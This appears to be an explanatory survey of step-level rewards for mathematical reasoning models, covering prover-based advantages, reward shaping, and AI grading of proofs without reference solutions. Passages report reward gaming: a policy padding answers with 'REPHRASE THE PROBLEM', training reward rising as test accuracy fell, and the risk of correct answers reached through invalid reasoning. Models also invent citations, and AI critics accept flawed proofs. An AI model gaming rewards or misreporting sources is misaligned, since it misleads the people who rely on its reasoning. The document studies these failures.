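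$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big(Q_\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A_\mu(s_h, a_h)\big)\Big]$$

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the model's parameters that makes step a more likely. Training applies that change in proportion to the reward, so steps with high rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The base policy can't usefully serve as its own prover in this formula. With μ = π, the reward becomes (1 + α)Q − αV. V is the value before the step, so it is the same for every possible next step. Adding the same amount to every step's reward has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The remaining term is 1 + α times the reward from outcome-only training, which is like using a larger learning rate.

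For example, the student with the equation in x² + 3x restates the problem 55% of the time (advantage 0), substitutes 20% of the time (advantage +25 points) and expands 25% of the time (advantage −20 points). The push on each step is its probability times its advantage, so outcome-only training gives a push of 0 to restating, +5 to substitution and −5 to expansion. Adding her own advantages with α = 1 doubles these pushes to 0, +10 and −10.

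This result is about averages over many samples. Real training uses few samples, and crediting each step separately can make the training updates less noisy. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues published at about the same time, relies on this by estimating the base policy's own advantages with fresh rollouts. Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO as the special case in which the prover is the base policy, and argue that it gains much less than a well-chosen prover would. They base this on theory and a toy experiment that both assume the advantages are known exactly, so noise plays little part in either.

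The base policy's own advantage does matter in a search, which chooses among steps from different partial solutions, as in the example of A and B. But if the base policy almost never succeeds from any partial solution, all its advantages are near zero and can't guide a search either.

### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A prover that always fails or always succeeds gives every step an advantage of zero. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the second case with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The base policy writes "10x + 9y = 25", which does not follow from them. A very capable prover detects the mistake, starts again and finds x = 1, y = 7, so the false line does not lower its success rate. A moderately capable prover subtracts the second equation from the false line and ends with a wrong answer, so its success rate falls.

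An easy way to get provers of different strengths is to give the base policy K attempts and keep the best one. If someone can recognise a correct attempt, and one attempt succeeds with probability Q, this best-of-K policy succeeds with probability

$$Q_K = 1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

Suppose a step raises the base policy's chance from 0.05 to 0.10.

| K | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
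| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.344 | 0.158 |
| 16 | 0.560 | 0.815 | 0.255 |
| 32 | 0.806 | 0.966 | 0.159 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The advantage is largest at K = 13 and is close to 0 by K = 128. The best K depends on how hard the problem is. For a step that raises the prover's chance of success per attempt from 0.5 to 0.6, the advantage is 0.10 with one attempt and 0.04 with four. If Q is 0 both before and after the step, the advantage is 0 for every K.

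A best-of-K prover ranks any two next steps in the same order as the base policy, because Q_K rises whenever Q rises. It also adds no information beyond the base policy's own success rates. Setlur and colleagues did not run the prover. They trained a model to predict Q for the base policy and put its predictions into the formula for Q_K.

Their toy experiment shows the same narrow range of useful provers. A small network had to write a sequence of ten symbols containing a hidden run of five, and earned a reward only if all five appeared in order. The prover was a simple program with an adjustable preference for the next correct symbol. With this preference set to 10, the network reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 rounds of training on the combined reward, compared with over 10,000 on outcome rewards alone. Only settings between 8 and 15 helped. The hidden sequence was built into the prover,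 so the experiment can't show how to get a useful prover when nobody knows the answer.

### The theorem and its two conditions

Setlur and colleagues also give a theorem about which provers help. Let π′ be the base policy after one small update with learning rate γ, and let ρ be a distribution over partial solutions. With α = 1, the theorem states that for some positive constant κ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[V_{\pi'}(s) - V_\pi(s)\right] \;\ge\; \kappa\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_\mu(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_\mu(s,a)\,A_\pi(s,a)\right]\Big]$$

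The variance is large if the prover's chances of success differ a lot between the steps that the base policy might take. The last term is positive if the prover and the base policy tend to favour the same steps, and negative if they tend to favour different ones. So a good prover's chances must differ between steps, and the steps it favours must not be too different from those the base policy favours. A weaker prover can help a stronger policy if the prover's chances vary more from step to step.

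The printed proof does not establish this bound, because it reverses a sign. One line contains the prover's average advantage under the old policy minus its average under the new one, and the next line has the new minus the old. The proof also ends with a minus sign before the last term, where the theorem has a plus. The variance term also can't be right for a fixed κ. If a base policy solves a problem one time in a billion, a small update changes the probability of each step by a small proportion, so the success rate will stay about the same, however sharply the prover distinguishes the steps.

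The two lemmas at the start of the proof do give the improvement for a very small update. At each partial solution that the base policy reaches, it is approximately γ times

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_\mu(s,a)\,A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

Outcome-only training already achieves the squared term, so the prover contributes only the product of the two advantages. Both conditions still apply in this version. The product averages to zero if the prover succeeds equally often from every step, and it is negative if the prover tends to succeed more often from the steps that the base policy does worse from.

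Here is the calculation for the student, whose squared term is 0.0225, with four possible provers.

| Prover | Chance after restating | After substituting | After expanding | Prover's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who never solves it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.0225 |
| A slightly better classmate | 50% | 80% | 30% | +0.0250 | 0.0475 |
| A student who tries small whole numbers but gets lost in substitutions | 30% | 10% | 55% | −0.0225 | 0 |
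| An expert | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.0225 |

The classmate roughly doubles the rate of improvement at this point. The student who tries whole numbers distinguishes the steps almost as sharply, but he favours the expansion, which she can't finish, so his advice cancels everything she would have learned from her own results.

The corrected version also limits how much a prover can help a policy that almost never succeeds. Such a policy's own advantages are near zero, so the product is too, and one update brings no measurable gain. The prover can still make some steps more common, but any gain has to come later, if the policy starts reaching partial solutions that it can finish.

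### Reward shaping

Adding rewards for intermediate steps, known in reinforcement learning as reward shaping, is an old practice that can go wrong. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one kind of added reward keeps the best policy for the original reward the best. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called a potential, and rewards each move by the potential after it minus the potential before it. Unless the designer knows more about the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form.

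The prover's advantage has the safe form, with the prover's value as the potential. Over a whole attempt, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_h A_\mu(s_h, a_h) = R - V_\mu(x)$$

where x is the problem and R is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the prover's chance is 30% at the start. In a correct attempt it might go from 30 to 30, 55, 80 and 100, for advantages of 0, 25, 25 and 20, which add up to 70. In a wrong attempt it might go to 55, 25 and 0, for advantages of 25, −30 and −25, which add up to −30. Every correct attempt totals 70 and every wrong one −30, however many steps it has, so a solver can't raise the total by padding.

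Values do not cancel in this way, so if each step earned the prover's value instead of its advantage, restating the problem would earn 0.30 every time. Setlur and colleagues tried rewarding steps with a strong prover's values, and the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Only one of the four examples they print ends with the right answer. The strong prover was as likely to succeed after the rephrasing as before, so the step had a high value but an advantage of about zero. With unlimited samples, values and advantages would work equally well as rewards, since the gap between them is the same for every possible next step. But training uses only a few sampled steps at a time, and if all of them earn large positive rewards, it reinforces whatever the policy happened to write. Using the base policy's initial values as step rewards also failed, as the training reward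 kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell.

Setlur and colleagues point out that their combined reward fits the safe form, and conclude that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But because of the cancellation, if training credited each step with all the advantages that come after it, the objective would be the expected value of R + α(R − V_μ(x)), which is (1 + α) times the outcome objective minus a constant. On average, the prover would then have no influence. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved something similar for learners that keep a table of estimated values. For these learners, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting with the potential as the initial estimate.

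Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation by crediting each step only with its own advantage. Their objective fixes the distribution of partial solutions to those the previous policy visited, so a step gets no credit or blame for where it leads. This lets the prover influence what the policy learns, but it also means the guarantee of Ng and colleagues no longer applies. If α is large, the policy can learn to prefer steps that suit the prover over steps that suit the policy itself.

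### Training the verifier

Measuring the prover's true success rate at every step takes a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict it. They sampled solutions to MATH problems, used 20 rollouts per step to give each step a soft rollout label, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Each base policy needed over 300,000 examples. To score a new step, they subtracted the prediction before the step from the prediction after it.

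Twenty rollouts give a rough measurement. If a step raises the prover's chance of success from 5% to 10%, there is a 39% chance that the 20 rollouts after the step contain no more successes than the 20 before it. The trained model can average out some of this noise by seeing many similar steps. Setlur and colleagues found that sampling more solutions with fewer rollouts each worked better with a small budget, while doing more rollouts per solution worked better with a large one. They also spent extra effort finding the first step in a wrong solution from which no rollout succeeded, which worked better than choosing solutions at random.

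### Results in search

Setlur and colleagues tested beam search with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. With the same N, beam search with the combined reward was 8 to 10% more accurate than sampling N whole solutions and using an outcome reward model to choose one.

They also measured how much less computation it needed to match the comparison method at 128 solutions. The abstract puts the saving at 1.5 to 5 times, and the chart gives 5 times for the smallest model, 2 for the middle one and 1.5 for the largest. The text of the same section gives 10, 10 and 5 times for the same models. The 2025 conference version did not resolve the difference, so the lower figures are safer.

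For the 9B model, search with the combined reward was 8 times as efficient as search with the base policy's value alone. It also found at least one correct solution more often. Both results support the argument about variety.

The best-of-K experiments used the 2B model with K from 2 to 32. At every search size, the prover with K = 4 did better than both weaker and stronger provers. The researchers then used the three models as provers for one another.

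| Base policy | Best prover among the three |
|---|---|
| 2B | 9B |
| 9B | 27B |
| 27B | 9B |

The largest model did best with a weaker prover, and the two smaller models did best with a stronger one. This fits the idea that a prover should sometimes, but not always, succeed when it starts from the base policy's partial solutions, though the evidence covers only three models. The best weight α was 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest.

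### Results in training

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues started from the 2B and 9B models after further training on their own correct solutions, and compared the combined reward with outcome rewards alone. With the combined reward, the 2B model reached about 25.8% accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the 9B model about 55.7%, and repeated runs differed by less than 0.3 points. The gain over outcome rewards was about 7% for the 2B model; for the 9B model, the main text gives more than 7% and an appendix gives 6%. To match outcome rewards, the combined reward needed about a sixth of the training rounds for the 2B model and a fifth for the 9B model. Each round took more computation because the verifier scored every step separately, but they estimate that the 2B model still needed less than half the total computation during reinforcement learning.

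The best prover for both models was the 2B model before reinforcement learning. So the 9B policy learned more from the 2B prover, which was weaker than it from the start, than from a copy of its earlier self. This is the clearest evidence that a prover need not be a better solver than the policy it helps train.

The result for the 2B policy is harder to explain. Its best prover was nearly identical to the policy at the start of training, and in theory a policy's own advantages add nothing to outcome rewards. The prover and policy became less alike as the policy improved, which could explain some of the gain. But some of it may also have come from less noisy credit for single steps, the benefit that VinePPO aims for. A comparison with VinePPO on the same models would help separate the two explanations.

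Setlur and colleagues also tried to make strong provers more useful by reducing the reward for a success according to how many steps the prover still needed. A helpful step would then earn more reward by shortening the rest of the solution. A 9B prover with this discount still trained the 2B policy less well than an ordinary 2B prover did. They attribute this to a strong prover's tendency to ignore the partial solution and write its own from the beginning, which takes about the same number of steps whatever partial solution it is given.

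These 2024 results come from one team, one family of models and one collection of problems. Later work, including the 2026 work on tests that expose software bugs, also compares rollout scores before and after a step, but it uses a different task and different labels, so it does not replicate these numbers. Setlur and colleagues note that they have no automatic way to choose a good prover for a policy that keeps changing, and that errors in the verifier's predictions limit what the method can achieve.

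### Should a wrong step earn a reward?

Setlur and colleagues write that a policy may need to produce "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" on its way to an answer. Outcome rewards treat every step of a failed attempt as equally bad. The prover's advantage gives credit to any step that raised the chance of success, valid or not, even if a later step ruined the attempt.

For example, the induction step with 2k − 1 in place of 2k + 1 would probably have a positive advantage under a prover that checks its algebra.

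The objection is that this teaches bad reasoning. Suppose a grader checks only the final answer to whether n⁴ + 4 is prime or composite for n greater than 1. A solver who writes "n⁴ + 4 is greater than 4, so it is composite" has made success certain. If the prover's chance was 80% before that line, the line earns 0.20, which might be more than a careful and correct first step earns. A policy trained on such rewards could get more answers right while its arguments get worse. That would harm people who need to trust the reasoning, and Uesato and colleagues gave that need as one reason for judging steps.

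The first of two replies is that the reward compares each step with the alternatives. The student's false identity n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − 2n² may have a positive advantage, but the correct identity would have a larger one, since it leaves the prover nothing to repair. Once the policy samples the correct identity, training moves probability towards it. The false factorisation (u − 4)(u − 2), which usually received a good hard label, lowers the student's chance of success from 55% to 25%, so its advantage is −30 percentage points under her own policy.

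The other reply is that the check on the finished attempt is at fault. If the check covers the whole argument, as a proof assistant's does, a false line can lead to success only if the prover repairs or discards it before finishing. The line "n⁴ + 4 is greater than 4, so it is composite" would get no credit unless it happened to help the prover find a real proof.

The second reply is stronger, but it does not apply to the experiments, which checked only final answers. Setlur and colleagues did not measure whether the trained policies' reasoning was sounder or less sound, so their results don't show how serious the objection is in practice.

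### What happens on unsolved problems

The method needs a prover that sometimes succeeds and a way to check whether each rollout succeeded. The experiments used the known answers in MATH for this check, and a proof assistant could do it for a formally stated problem.

Setlur and colleagues report that their method solves "novel" problems, meaning problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. After training with the combined reward, and with a beam search of only 16 or 32, the model solved substantially more of these than after training with outcome rewards, though most stayed unsolved. These are MATH problems with known answers, and a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The result shows that the method can help with problems that are hard for the base model, as long as the verifier has learned from problems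 on which rollouts sometimes succeed.

A separate prover is most clearly useful where the base policy always fails and the prover sometimes succeeds. Suppose the base policy's chance of success is zero from every partial solution, and a step raises the prover's chance from 1% to 4%. The base policy's own rewards are all zero, but the step's advantage under the prover is 0.03, which training can use to make the step more common. Prakash and Buvanesh's star-shaped graphs, where no rollout from any partial solution succeeded, would be a good test, since a larger model could presumably find the path.

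No prover is known to succeed on an open problem. A measured advantage can be nonzero only if at least one rollout from before or after the step succeeded, and a successful rollout is a complete solution. So if the success check is reliable, rollouts will measure zero progress for every step until the problem is solved. The measurements may still be useful afterwards for training a policy on other problems, but they come too late to guide the search for the first solution.

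A larger K doesn't help. Suppose a step raises the base policy's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million. With K at about 693,000, the best-of-K formula turns this into an advantage of 0.25. But 20 rollouts can't distinguish one in a million from zero, and at that K an error of one in a million in the predicted success rate can look like a major advance or setback.

The verifier needs no answer key after training, so someone could use it to score each step of an attempt at Goldbach's conjecture. Setlur and colleagues found that at every stage of a MATH solution, the combined reward predicted the final outcome better than the base policy's value did, and the difference mattered most in the early steps. But if the prover can't prove a conjecture from any partial solution anyone has reached, the correct prediction is zero before and after each step. A score above zero is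 then either an error or a guess about what a better prover could do, based on how steps in competition problems tend to turn out. The guess might be good, as Heesch's judgements by eye were, but Heesch could test his against arrangements that he or a computer later checked. Nobody can test the verifier's guesses about Goldbach's conjecture this way until somebody proves or refutes it, so researchers have also looked for measures of progress that need no rollouts.

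## Can validity be judged when no solution is known?

Rollouts can't measure progress on an open problem, because a successful rollout would already be a solution. Validity looks easier to judge. The argument that a grader can still judge it goes like this:

1. A step is valid if it follows from the problem's assumptions, accepted results and the earlier steps.
2. The grader has all of these as soon as the solver writes the step.
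3. A competent grader who has them can tell whether the step follows.
4. So a competent grader can judge the step without knowing how the problem ends, or whether anyone will ever solve it.

This is the locality argument, which holds that a step's validity depends only on what comes before it. The history of the four-colour theorem supports it. Heawood refuted Kempe's proof 86 years before anyone proved the theorem, using only Kempe's argument and a map on which it failed. Referees do much the same when they check the first proof of a theorem, since they have no earlier proof to compare it with.

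Line 1 is only the definition of validity. Lines 2 and 3 are claims about graders, and both can fail. The grader has to find and read the papers that contain the accepted results. The problem may rest on assumptions that its author never wrote down. Written proofs also have gaps, so whether a step follows depends on how big a gap the grader accepts.

### What a proof assistant settles

With a proof assistant, the locality argument works almost perfectly, because the software checks a step toward Goldbach's conjecture exactly as it checks a step in a textbook exercise. But the software can't determine whether an unproved lemma is true, or whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

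Problem 3 in the second batch of First Proof illustrates the trouble with lemmas. It concerns a weighted average of several coin tosses, where each coin lands heads with probability p, heads count as 1 and tails count as 0. The problem is to find the values of p for which this average is at least p with probability at least p. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the cases up to p = 1/3 to two lemmas, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that the reduction appears correct. The reduction could compile in Lean with a placeholder for each lemma. But even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would be a form of an open conjecture. That conjecture is probably at least as hard as the one that the people who set the problem had connected to it.

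The other difficulty came up in work on Erdős Problem 539. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) describes an AI system of the same name that attempts open mathematical problems. Problem 539 starts with n different positive whole numbers and divides each one by its greatest common divisor with each number in the set in turn. For 1, 2, 3 and 6, the different results are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The problem asks how few different results there can be. Published bounds had put the answer between about n^(1/2) and n^(2/3), and the system's proof lowered the upper exponent to 1/2.

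Human experts checked the proof, and another AI system wrote its main parts in Lean. The team then read the Lean statements to confirm that they meant the right thing, which software could not do for them. The Lean version proves that the exponent is 1/2. The paper also gives a more precise upper bound, which depends only on the written proof. Saying only that the result "was checked in Lean" could easily suggest that Lean had checked this bound too.

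### Accepted results have to exist

Proofs rely on theorems from other papers, and language models often get those theorems wrong. On a metric geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth and immediately deduced the answer. The deduction would be valid if the theorem existed, but Guth's paper contains no such statement.

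The same model made a subtler error in its solution to the stochastic analysis problem. It cited a real result but claimed that the conclusion held everywhere instead of almost everywhere, and that difference was the problem's central difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Referees found citations that were wrong, were invented or did not support the claims made in at least 12 of the 39 submissions in that batch.

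A grader can catch these errors without knowing a solution, but needs the cited paper and enough knowledge to read it. The locality argument therefore still holds if the grader can consult the literature as well as the proof. But a grader who trusts citations without checking them can pass a proof whose only hard step is a cited theorem that nobody has proved.

### ProofCouncil on open problems

ProofCouncil checks proofs without a reference solution. An "author" writes and revises a proof, and a "critic" looks for gaps and errors. Both are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with the same tools. The critic keeps a record of earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. If a critic with a record of earlier rounds accepts a proof, a fresh critic audits it, and the system returns the proof as a solution only if the fresh critic also accepts it. The author can also query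 a panel of language models or request computer algebra.

Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and sent the outputs to the researchers who had posed the problems. They received 21 reviews.

| Reviewer's judgement | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting full verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
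| No errors, but no progress | 4 |
| Misread the problem | 2 |

These reviewers had no solution to compare with, so their reviews are evidence that experts can judge an argument without one. In four cases they found no errors but also no progress, as with a proof that n⁴ + 4 is greater than n⁴. No reviewer reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was mathematically false.

The evidence is limited because three of the 30 problems produced no output due to technical errors, and six outputs had not been reviewed. The team changed its prompts after feedback on earlier runs, so the 21 reviews cover more than one version of the system. A reviewer who reports no errors may have read less closely than a referee would, especially if the output made no progress on the problem.

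In the two misread cases, the system proved an easier version of the problem. Each step followed from the author's assumptions, but those weren't the researcher's. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to notice because it shares the author's reading of the problem. They needed someone who knew the intended meaning to catch the misreading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks this separately by asking a model whether the theorem at the head of a proof matches the original problem. This should catch a proof that changes the question, but it won't help if the checking model misreads the question in the same way.

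### Where the critic and the referees disagreed

ProofCouncil also entered the second batch of First Proof, where referees accepted its solutions to six of the ten problems with at most minor revisions. It submitted nothing for one problem because of repeated timeouts. Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic kept the system from accepting incorrect solutions on almost all the problems. Three cases show how an informal grader without a reference can go wrong.

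| Problem | ProofCouncil's critic | Referees' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (probability) | Rejected every version | Minor revisions |
| 8 (matroids and tropical geometry) | Accepted | Reject |
| 10 (von Neumann algebras) | Accepted seven versions when it remembered earlier rounds; fresh copies rejected all seven | Major revisions |

Schmitt and colleagues count problem 3 as a failure of the critic, but its verdict may have been reasonable. The problem asks for every value of p. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, but from 1/3 down it proved the inequality only for certain fractions, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which left most of that range open. The mathematicians who set the problem hadn't settled that range either, since their own proof stops at p = 10⁻⁴⁶. Someone who knew this could accept the partial answer as good, while a critic given only the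 question could fairly call it incomplete. The two verdicts may therefore differ over partial credit but agree on every step.

In problem 10 the same model gave opposite verdicts on the same text, so its memory must have made the difference. A critic that remembers its own objections may only check whether the author has answered them, whereas a fresh critic has to read the whole proof. Using a fresh critic is easy and worked in all seven tests, but those tests were all on drafts of one proof.

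ProofCouncil has since done better. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system solved nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. In the third batch, a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank submission scored zero, so a critic that accepted proofs too easily could lose its system points.

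### A gap that looked minor

The submitted solution to problem 8 depended on a technical claim that its cited references did not prove. After the contest, Schmitt and colleagues showed the submission to GPT-5.5 Pro again, in three stages. Given only the submission, the model identified roughly the right part as the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recommended major revisions and acknowledged that the missing part was substantial. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved and that the references did not support it.

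The claim had no support at any stage, and a grader could have found that out by reading the references. The model at first misestimated how much work the missing argument would take. First Proof's grades depend on that amount of work. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to call for minor revisions if a mathematician in the field could fix the flaw so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair, and for major revisions otherwise. Applying this rule means judging how hard the rest of the proof is for a particular kind of solver, which is a question about progress.

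The same thing can happen with an easy problem. Suppose a solver writes, "For every n greater than 1, n⁴ + 4 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, so it is composite." The claim about the product is true, and the conclusion follows from it. A grader who knows the factorisation will see that one line is missing, but a grader who doesn't will see only a restatement of the problem and can't tell from the solver's text whether the missing argument is one line or a hundred pages. If validity allows gaps that a competent reader could fill, then judging validity includes estimating how hard a gap is to fill, and on an open problem there may be no solution to correct a bad estimate.

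A stricter rule avoids the estimate. The grader accepts a step only if it can write out the missing argument, and otherwise marks the step as not established. Under this rule, a grader who couldn't prove the technical claim in problem 8 would have had to mark it as not established, however minor the gap seemed. But the grader will fail to accept some valid proofs because it isn't skilled enough to follow them. It can also fill a gap with a bad argument, so the rule makes wrong acceptances less likely but doesn't rule them out.

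The three-stage test covers one problem and one model, and the model may have changed its mind partly out of deference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested for such deference by giving graders a deliberately false solution to school and textbook physics questions. Some graders then gave almost no marks to correct answers because they differed from it. Claude's marks had a rank correlation with human marks of 0.885 when it was given a correct solution and 0.719 when it was given a false one. Gemini's correlation was higher with no solution (0.845) than with a false one (0.744). In problem 8 the human solution was correct, and the referees were even harsher than the model became, but a grader that changes its verdict after seeing a reference may not have understood the error.

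### Graders with and without a reference

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad to make 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, and had experts grade each from 0 to 7. Language models then graded the proofs in two settings, one with a reference solution and a marking scheme and one with only the problem and the proof.

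The score was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference and marking scheme, and the best model without them reached 0.53.

Ospanov and colleagues say the drop occurs because a grader without a reference must first solve the problem and then grade the attempt against its own solution. These models may try to do this, but the definition of validity doesn't require it. If it did, nobody could grade an attempt at an open problem, yet Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof without having a proof himself.

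The design of the test also makes the reference look more important for judging validity than it is. Each flawed proof was a correct solution with errors added, so a grader with the reference could find many of the errors by comparing the two texts. The grader without a reference also lacked the marking scheme and had to guess how many points each part was worth, so it could find every error and still give the wrong grade. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) also mixes error-finding with scoring in research mathematics, using a grading prompt that requires both a list of errors and a single score from 0 to 7.

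The average difference between grading with and without the reference solution was only 0.06, based on each model's most common grade across 16 attempts. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the reference. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

A cleaner test of validity asks a grader to find the first wrong step. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with and without the final answer on *ProcessBench* and on OPV-Bench, its own set of about 2,200 expert-marked solutions. The table gives three graders' accuracy at naming the exact step or correctly reporting that there was no error. Each grader's verdict was the majority vote of eight judgments per solution.

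| Grader | *ProcessBench*, with answer | Without | OPV-Bench, with answer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B (trained by Wu and colleagues) | 80.1% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 67.0% | 56.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 84.7% | 61.0% | 57.9% |

On ProcessBench, the answer made little difference to these three. On OPV-Bench, all eleven graders that Wu and colleagues tested did worse without the answer, though one lost only 0.3 points. The errors in OPV-Bench are subtler because its solutions come from stronger models.

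No step is justified by the final answer, so the answer can't change whether a step is valid. But a grader who knows the final answer is wrong also knows that at least one step is wrong, and so has reason to keep looking. On an open problem there is no known answer to check against, so a grader who has read a long solution and found no errors has less reason to read it again. The errors in such attempts are also likely to be more like those in OPV-Bench than those in *ProcessBench*.

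A stronger grader can partly make up for a missing reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models matched the most capable ones at passing or failing olympiad proofs when both had a reference solution. It cites another study in which cheap models without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the best ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried cheaper models as proof checkers, found them inaccurate or biased towards certain solvers, and restricted its benchmark to problems with final answers.

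Good average results can also hide wrong individual verdicts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends that people check individual grades. Grading errors can roughly cancel out in the averages used to rank models, but a mathematician with a single claimed proof of a conjecture needs that verdict to be right.

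### Errors that solver and reviewer share

Many AI systems have one copy of a model check another copy's work. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a random sample of 200 conjectures, each from a different recent mathematics paper, to avoid the bias of looking only at famous successes. They gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two stronger models received only the conjectures that were still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

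The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each proposal then went to a new instance of the model that produced it for review, and 84% passed, including all 17 from the strongest model. Jenne and colleagues looked over the reviews for obvious problems but did not have experts check the mathematics. They warn that the solver and reviewer may make the same mathematical errors, and that their figures should not be read as rates of newly solved problems.

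Suppose the reviewer never rejects a correct proposal. If a share w of the proposals is wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of those, the pass rate is 1 − wc. Very different values of w and c can therefore give a pass rate of 84%.

| Proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals that the reviewer catches | Pass rate | Wrong proposals among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
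| 40% | 40% | 84% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% | 76% |

If the reviewer tends to miss the errors the solver makes, c is low, and the pass rate goes up as the reviewing gets worse. To estimate c, someone has to check a sample of the proposals by other means, such as expert review or a proof assistant.

Running the same reviewer again doesn't help much. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), graders marked 300 answers about solar-cell materials twice and gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time without a reference, compared with 99.7% with one. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a grader can make the same mistake both times.

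Using a different company's model may help, though there is little evidence on how much. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared language models' marks for university-level proofs with human marks and found almost no tendency for models to be more generous to proofs from their own family. The largest such effect was small. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that was especially likely to miss its own family's errors would have overmarked their proofs. However, the comparison can't detect errors that every family makes, and models from different companies may learn the same misconceptions from similar training data.

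The reviewer's instructions also matter. Jenne and colleagues told their proof reviewer to check the hypotheses of every outside theorem, to say explicitly when it filled in a routine detail, and not to repair substantive gaps silently. They also allowed it to return an inconclusive verdict. These instructions come close to the strict rule for problem 8, although the reviewer still has to decide which details are routine.

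Some of the proposed counterexamples were correct but beside the point, such as the trivial group, which has only one element, and a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians who posed these conjectures meant to exclude such cases and didn't say so. A reviewer who checks only the written conditions will accept such a counterexample, and every step will be valid. Jenne and colleagues had tried to extract the necessary context from each paper automatically, but other models often judged the result insufficient, because specialists leave some assumptions unstated.

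Later models sometimes found faults in earlier attempts. In one response, the strongest model labeled the previous attempt's "core perimeter inequality" false. This is also a model's judgment, but it comes from a more capable model than the one it corrects.

The attempts that ended without a resolution had a median of six, five and eight proved statements for the three models respectively, and Jenne and colleagues write that they give the impression of being almost finished. But attempts with more proved statements, or more words, were no more likely to lead to a resolution by the next model.

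## Computable stand-ins for progress

Counting proved statements didn't help Jenne and colleagues predict which attempts would lead to a resolution, but they could do it while the conjectures were still open. Rollouts give no measure of progress on an open problem until one of them succeeds. Other measures that don't require a solution include the predicted number of remaining steps, the number of subgoals closed, the size of an improvement on a published record, and the solver's success on easier versions of the problem. Any of these can improve without the solver getting closer to a solution.

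### Predicted steps remaining

George and colleagues trained a model to predict how many steps remain in a proof. They trained it on the shortest proofs that ReProver, an existing automated prover, could find for theorems from Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics) and another large collection.

Most of these proofs were trivial. The average length was 2.47 steps, so a model could have done well by always guessing 1 or 2. George and colleagues therefore kept only 1% of the data from proofs of one to five steps and all of the data from proofs of more than 20, which raised the average to 10.1. Their model reads the current goals and the commands so far, and outputs a number.

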